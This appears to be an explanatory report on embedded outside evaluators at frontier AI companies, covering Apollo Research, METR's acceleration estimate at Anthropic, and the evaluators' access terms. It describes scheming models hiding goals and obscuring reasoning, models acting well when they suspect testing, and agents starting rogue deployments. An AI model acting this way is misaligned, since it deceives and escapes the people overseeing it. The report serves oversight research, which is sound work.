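All of these methods can miss a problem if the evaluator sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why, using the example of scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. To escape detection, a scheming model must choose well when to act on those goals, and its reasoning must be too obscure for evaluators to work out what it would do in other situations. The finished model may meet both conditions even if an earlier version did not. For example, a model might openly write halfway through training that it is playing along to protect its goals, and further training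 might stop it from writing this without changing the goals.

Apollo Research considers it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain. Earlier checkpoints would not help if a model learned to scheme undetectably from the start. Apollo Research also intends to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them. Its argument is still strong because it identifies three kinds of evidence that testing the final checkpoint cannot provide.

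- **Earlier checkpoints.** The evaluator can track a tendency as it rises and falls during training. A developer can run the evaluator's tests itself, but an evaluator who can question the checkpoints directly can also follow up surprises.
- **Training data.** The evaluator can see whether the model misbehaved during its real training and earned a reward for it. That would be more worrying than the same behaviour in an artificial test, because training would have reinforced it.
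- **The developer's decisions.** Staff who notice alarming reasoning may respond by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the effect is much like training the model to hide its thoughts. Only a record of the fixes would show how many there were.

Mistakes in training can matter in the same way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a technical error that led Anthropic to base rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. The error could have taught the model to make its reasoning look good, making its chain of thought less trustworthy. Anthropic disclosed the error, but an outsider testing the finished model would have had little chance of discovering it.

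By September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Apollo Research was arguing that evaluators need to work inside the company. It cited evaluation awareness and the risks of internal use, which may arise long before release.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published two days later, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

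1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would notice any reasoning about it.

Tests of the final checkpoint mainly address the second claim, and perhaps part of the fourth. In November, Apollo Research announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI that covers all four claims, with six evaluators and agreed limits on access (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*).

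Evaluators can study earlier checkpoints while training continues, so this testing need not delay a product. Tests of the final checkpoint take place when the company is waiting to release the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also favours testing at intervals, for example when a model in training outperforms the previous best, and again after significant updates or new tools.

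### Access to systems, staff and documents

Testing a model cannot show how well the company controls its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out three sources of evidence on that question.

The most direct level of access is to the company's live systems. An evaluator can send a harmless imitation of bad behaviour through the monitoring system and see whether an alert reaches anyone. The same test on a copy built for remote testing may give a different result, because developers constantly change the original. METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure.

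Staff can explain what a company's written procedures leave out, and documents can show whether the company followed them. If a policy requires a safety review before release, decision records may show that the review took place, while interviews may reveal that nobody felt able to object. An evaluator with only one of these sources could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

An older case from social media shows the value of documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes how Facebook's news feed ranking, around 2017, gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. A tester studying the feed from outside might have noticed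 a lot of angry posts, but an auditor who read the ranking formula could have asked the company to justify it.

Even at this level, an evaluator sees only part of the company. Employees may withhold information or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and the company can choose which documents to provide. Findings about monitoring can go out of date within weeks. The evaluator also has to know what to ask for, which is difficult if the company has not mentioned a model or training run.

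### How far readers can rely on the result

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions and which mistakes the audit could still contain. They are particularly concerned with "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company, such as a single model, and draws conclusions about the whole company.

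| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box access, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that need skilled testing to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
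| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access, with the whole company in scope | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
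| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; checks on hardware, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor would need AAL-4 for its conclusions to be reliable even if the company were actively trying to deceive it.

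Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

More access does not always bring more assurance. An evaluator with an employee's permissions who spends three weeks on one monitoring system may learn a lot about that system but little about the rest of the company. Readers of the evaluation therefore need to know what the evaluator was allowed to see, how much of the company it examined, and for how long.

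### Whether deeper access is worth the cost

Deeper access takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, and gives more people a chance to leak something valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concludes that no form of access is best in every respect, and warns that overly broad access creates its own risks. A sceptical developer might add that its own staff already use white-box methods and that outsiders would mostly repeat their work.

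The evidence does not fully answer this objection. No outsider had piloted white-box access on a closed model by January 2026, so the case for it then rested mainly on experiments with open-weight models and on developers' own work. These show that white-box methods can uncover things that black-box tests miss, but not how often an outside team would find something that the developer's team had missed with the same tools. The best way to find out would be to give several teams the same closed model with different levels of access and compare their reports.

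Deeper access would add little for some questions. An evaluator needs only a list of requests and a few days to check whether a filter blocks common requests for nerve-agent recipes. But black-box access is not enough to learn whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test, as the o3 and Mythos Preview experiments show. The objection therefore supports matching access to the question rather than limiting all evaluators to black-box access.

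Matching access to risk is a common proposal. Charnock and colleagues would accept AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments are particularly valuable when a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability or the developer is trying out new safeguards. But someone has to judge the risk first. If a developer classifies a model as low-risk based on black-box tests, it also avoids the deeper tests that might have shown the classification was wrong.

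## What have evaluators with inside access found?

Most published findings from evaluators with inside access come from METR. In 2026 it measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, assessed the internal use of AI at four companies, and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The study of Anthropic's progress was the most extensive. After eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it could not publish most of its evidence.

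### How fast Anthropic is progressing

If AI helps to build better AI, each model could shorten the wait for the next one and leave less time to test it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems.

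METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's capabilities had started to grow faster and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, employees' use of AI, and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

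*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance. It worked from Anthropic's records of those models' scores, so any mistake in the records would have carried over into METR's estimate.

The public part of the estimate rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Models soon score near the top of any single benchmark, but an index that links easier and harder ones can track progress for longer.

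METR then had to date each model. Outsiders would use the release date, but some of these models were never released, and for those METR used the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Finally, METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. As an invented example, if the scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after, the ratio would be 1.9.

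METR found a ratio of about 1.9, which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. METR also published several other figures, which are easy to confuse with this one.

| Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main estimate of how much faster the index has grown since October 2025 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for the main estimate, covering only the uncertainty in each model's score |
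| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range of estimates when METR analysed the same benchmarks in other reasonable ways |
| 1.4 | Estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on unpublished evidence; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. According to Brinsa, it leaves out the uncertainty about which models to include, and the estimate also depends heavily on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. A benchmark score shows only what share of the tasks a model solved, so a rise from 90% to 95% is a large gain in ability if the last few tasks are far harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when this assumption was changed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The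 problem is likely to get worse, since Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more of its benchmarks.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would give less reason to doubt the 1.9. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio.

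The scores of newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had already published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

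The published evidence shows that Anthropic's benchmark scores have probably been rising faster. It supports any particular figure for the speedup much less strongly, and the METR team did not agree unanimously on "about twice". The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

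### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as hiring more researchers or spending more on training. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, METR thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

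Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. As a rough calculation, if progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, the average answer was that staff worked about 12 times faster with Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

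Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how researchers could feel 12 times faster while the company's progress only doubled. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while the compute part stays at one, the methods part must triple. If methods used to contribute two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

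Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combines them with a standard formula from economics:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, effective labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making methods improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

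Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak confirmation. The formula is very simple, Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a large boost to individual researchers could produce a much smaller boost to the company.

AI was mostly helping people do research rather than replacing them. METR wrote that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may matter more for forecasts than the figure of 1.9, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

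### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so its report included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret information, but wrote that the table and notes elsewhere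 in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. The evidence would therefore not necessarily settle the matter, and the redacted pages probably do not contain proof of a doubling. But redactions do more harm when evidence is ambiguous, because it helps to have many people look at it, and here only a few could.

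Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety argument, since a method for faster AI research would help every competitor, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

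Readers can see the index scores, including those of unreleased models, and check whether a different starting date or choice of models would change the trend. They can also compare the scores of public models with Epoch AI's independent scores. They cannot verify the scores of models that Anthropic never released, so they can only partly check that Anthropic sped up. They can hardly check METR's claim that AI deserves most of the credit for the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, writes that METR's reasons for this claim have been removed from the public version.

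Anthropic also dropped part of the project before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR disclosed the change, so the public at least knows that nobody outside the company has checked the split.

### The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report

Inside access also let METR compare the Risk Report that Anthropic issued in August with a private version, which Anthropic provided along with other unpublished data. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

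These conclusions don't conflict, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, sets two conditions for reaching the threshold of "dramatically accelerated" progress. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The change must also plausibly be due to AI rather than other inputs such as computing power.

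In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

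The public statement was true, because 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would probably have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when the company thought it might have passed it. Chan and Huamani quote METR's broader verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Even an expert outsider could not have discovered this from the public version alone. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing METR to publish the comparison.

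Whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between those dates, a ratio of about two could overstate how close the company is to the threshold. Cotra still interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

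METR had also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning in an earlier review. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

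METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before being able to fully automate it. Nine months after that risk report, METR concluded that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

METR accepted the February conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in key fields, and after the model's release there were no public reports of it automating any of those fields. The second piece of evidence was available to anyone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites, and that METR did not review whether the company was right to leave this evidence out.

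In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but disputed part of the case for it. If METR had published only a verdict of "low risk", the public would not have known about the disagreement.

### Four companies in one assessment

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, is most useful as a model of how to assess several competitors at once. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It looked at each company as a whole and did not wait for a product release, so it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals. The process had four stages:

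1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four, which the companies saw a week in advance but had no right to approve.

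METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, for example against a company's efforts to detect it and shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

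The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements. But a company could leave at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced the departure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four that finished had started and then left.

METR flagged redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced some of these choices. The report is therefore much better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them, and it does not show which had the weakest controls.

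### Six days at OpenAI

Charnock and colleagues report that outside teams testing companies' internal monitoring have found gaps the companies had missed. Investigating a past incident is harder, because evaluators have to reconstruct it from whatever records they can get.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026 investigating how the company's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved. They could read what it had written and done, but could not put it back in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again. This seriously limited the investigation, because the most direct way to test an explanation of a model's behaviour is to change one detail, such as the wording of the task, and see what the model does.

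The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure, which would have made it hard to check the model's account of its actions against independent records of what happened on the company's computers.

The investigators also could not read everything they received. The incident had produced so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An agent might have missed an important passage without leaving any sign of it. More time or staff would have reduced this problem, but only OpenAI could have given the investigators the model.

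### What outsiders could have found

Outsiders could have discovered some of the acceleration at Anthropic. The company publicly reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

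Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI may well write longer code than people do. Even if Kwa is right, output per researcher is not the same as the company's rate of progress. Under Cotra's formula, doubling labour makes the discovery of new methods about 1.4 times as fast. If methods and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. An estimate of "more than double" the output per researcher is therefore compatible with anything from a modest to a dramatic acceleration.

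Outsiders can also look for changes of pace in public benchmark results. Epoch AI did this with four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them, but not the fourth, accelerated around the time reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. But developers made several changes within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so outsiders could not tell from the timing alone which change was responsible.

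METR had a similar problem at Anthropic but had better evidence. It could rule out training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's progress because it had seen the company's compute figures, which outsiders cannot reliably estimate for recent models. Inside access helped METR a little in estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing and a great deal in explaining that pace.

The other findings depended more on access. METR used public tests and literature in the Frontier Risk Report, but it also needed to test models unavailable to the public and to learn how the companies monitored them. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, but it could not see the reasoning of OpenAI's model at the time. Only someone who had read both versions of Anthropic's August report could have found the difference between them.

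### What a few volunteers can show

All of these companies agreed to give METR access. A company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, so the volunteers may well be more careful than the rest of the industry, or at least more confident of what an evaluator will find. Good results from volunteers are therefore weak evidence about companies that did not take part. Bad results are more informative, because if evaluators find serious weaknesses at the volunteers, there is little reason to assume that the others do better.

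The assessments also covered narrow subjects over short periods. METR's estimate of progress covers one company, Anthropic, in October 2026, and METR described that company as changing quickly. Applying the figure to Google or OpenAI would be a mistake, particularly as it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

The evaluators' reliability is even harder to judge, because METR led or took part in every case and no second team has independently examined the same evidence. If Anthropic gave its unredacted data to another group, that group might attribute 50% of the acceleration to AI instead of 80%, and the public could not tell which estimate was better.

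## On what terms do companies admit evaluators and let them publish?

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said that outside evaluators should work inside frontier developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every such company give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others decided. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. Amodei also mentioned the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

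Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is weaker than a commitment. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The phrase "employee-like" leaves many of an evaluator's terms unclear. Employees of a large company cannot read everything, usually may not publish what they learn, and can be fired. An evaluator may want an employee's access to systems and colleagues, but needs much stronger rights to publish and much stronger protection against removal. The pledges mainly covered access, so the companies and evaluators still had to negotiate most of the terms that matter to the public.

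### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company hardware and workspace in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Amodei promised that the access would be ongoing.

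METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* on the French technology site Clubic, wrote that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, which is true of METR's conclusions but less so of its evidence. In METR's November assessment, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

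The public now learns more than it did from METR's first visit, in March. METR (2026) announced that its test of Anthropic's monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, and that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. Most METR employees therefore could not check the public summary against the full findings.

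Anthropic also gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. These include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it. Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. This fairly describes the legal position but ignores the harm that revoking it would do to Anthropic's reputation. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, everyone would know, and many people would assume the worst. Quietly refusing a few requests would do less harm to its reputation, which is why METR's right to describe the limits on its work matters so much.

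### OpenAI and four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilots focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and each organisation has its own subject and access.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, and relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and records of what staff changed during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's plan to publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on testing, internal use and detectability.

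METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and query relevant checkpoints, which it could not do when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment to test the company's monitoring.

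Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed account of its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and safety documents. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

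Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less about the company from it than from the other three pilots.

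OpenAI can redact confidential information from evaluators' reports and ask the evaluators to delay publication. A delay can give the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. It can also make a report less useful, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the report is published.

The new terms are considerably better than OpenAI's old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and the company reviewed their work for accuracy as well as confidentiality. The contracts treated both the output of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential, so a tester who felt that the contract had distorted a report could not freely explain how.

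Under the 2026 terms, Apollo Research and Transluce can describe the conditions they worked under and say how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo Research remove a finding only because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, apart from the redactions and one other restriction.

Transluce may study OpenAI's internal-only models but may not publish results about them. This is a serious restriction because the risks of internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company but is still part of OpenAI.

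### What employees tell evaluators

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

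Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that the software monitoring OpenAI's internal agents was switched off for a week in spring. Apollo Research could check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it found one, publish that without relying on the engineer. If it could not see those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo Research had heard something it could not use, but probably not what it was.

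Some such rule is reasonable because the engineer might be mistaken or might be describing a test system. A formal attestation also puts the company on the record, which would make it harder for OpenAI to deny the story later. Journalists and auditors prefer documents to hearsay.

The rule works badly for undocumented facts. An employee may know that a manager discouraged objections to a release, or that everyone ignores an alarm because it goes off too often. Evaluators interview staff largely to learn things like this, but Apollo Research could hardly prove them from the model's training data, so publication would depend on OpenAI confirming something embarrassing about itself.

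OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo Research can talk to freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before the two can have a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage employees from raising concerns privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list and seek official statements about things they had heard informally.

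### The dismissals at OpenAI

A month before it announced these rules, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about dealings with outsiders. The allegations included sharing confidential information with METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a role that would have required him to share a good deal of non-public information with METR. The dispute is about whether he and Balesni went further than the company allowed.

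In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they did. They write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about new model designs.

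The allegation against Wang was different. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the letter states that the company's IT staff failed to remove that access when asked. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.

The letter is the researchers' account, and outsiders cannot check it against OpenAI's records. Both sides could be partly right, because if the rules were unclear, OpenAI and its researchers could sincerely disagree about whether something was a breach of confidence or part of the job. A company must be able to punish leaks, and developers would be harder to persuade to admit evaluators if their staff could tell the evaluators anything. But OpenAI had asked Korbak to work closely with METR, so it had a particular duty to make the limits clear in advance.

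The dismissals of the three researchers probably affected other employees too, because people who have seen a colleague lose a job after working with evaluators have a reason to tell the next ones less. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. The November rules are clearer, but mostly because they restrict such work. Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but it gave the four evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

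In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the firings show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so may hear mostly from unhappy employees. But the dismissals do show that evaluators depend on people the company can fire, and a right to publish cannot make up for those people being afraid to talk.

### The evaluators' own conditions

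The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, less than a week after Altman's pledge. The letter's five minimum conditions are a useful standard for judging the two companies' terms because the signatories wrote them before either company had announced its own. However, some signatories work for organisations that now have agreements with OpenAI.

| Minimum condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
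|---|---|---|
| **Independence.** The evaluator keeps editorial control, has no other significant business with the company, and takes no payment that depends on its findings. | Anthropic has no veto. METR took no payment for its November assessment. | Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no payment. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |
| **Different viewpoints.** The company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them report disagreements. | METR has much the best access. SecureBio and Accenture have less. | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards. |
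| **Transparency.** The evaluator can publish its methods, findings and terms, and speak to the board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests. | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain their limits. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, but can go to a board committee. |
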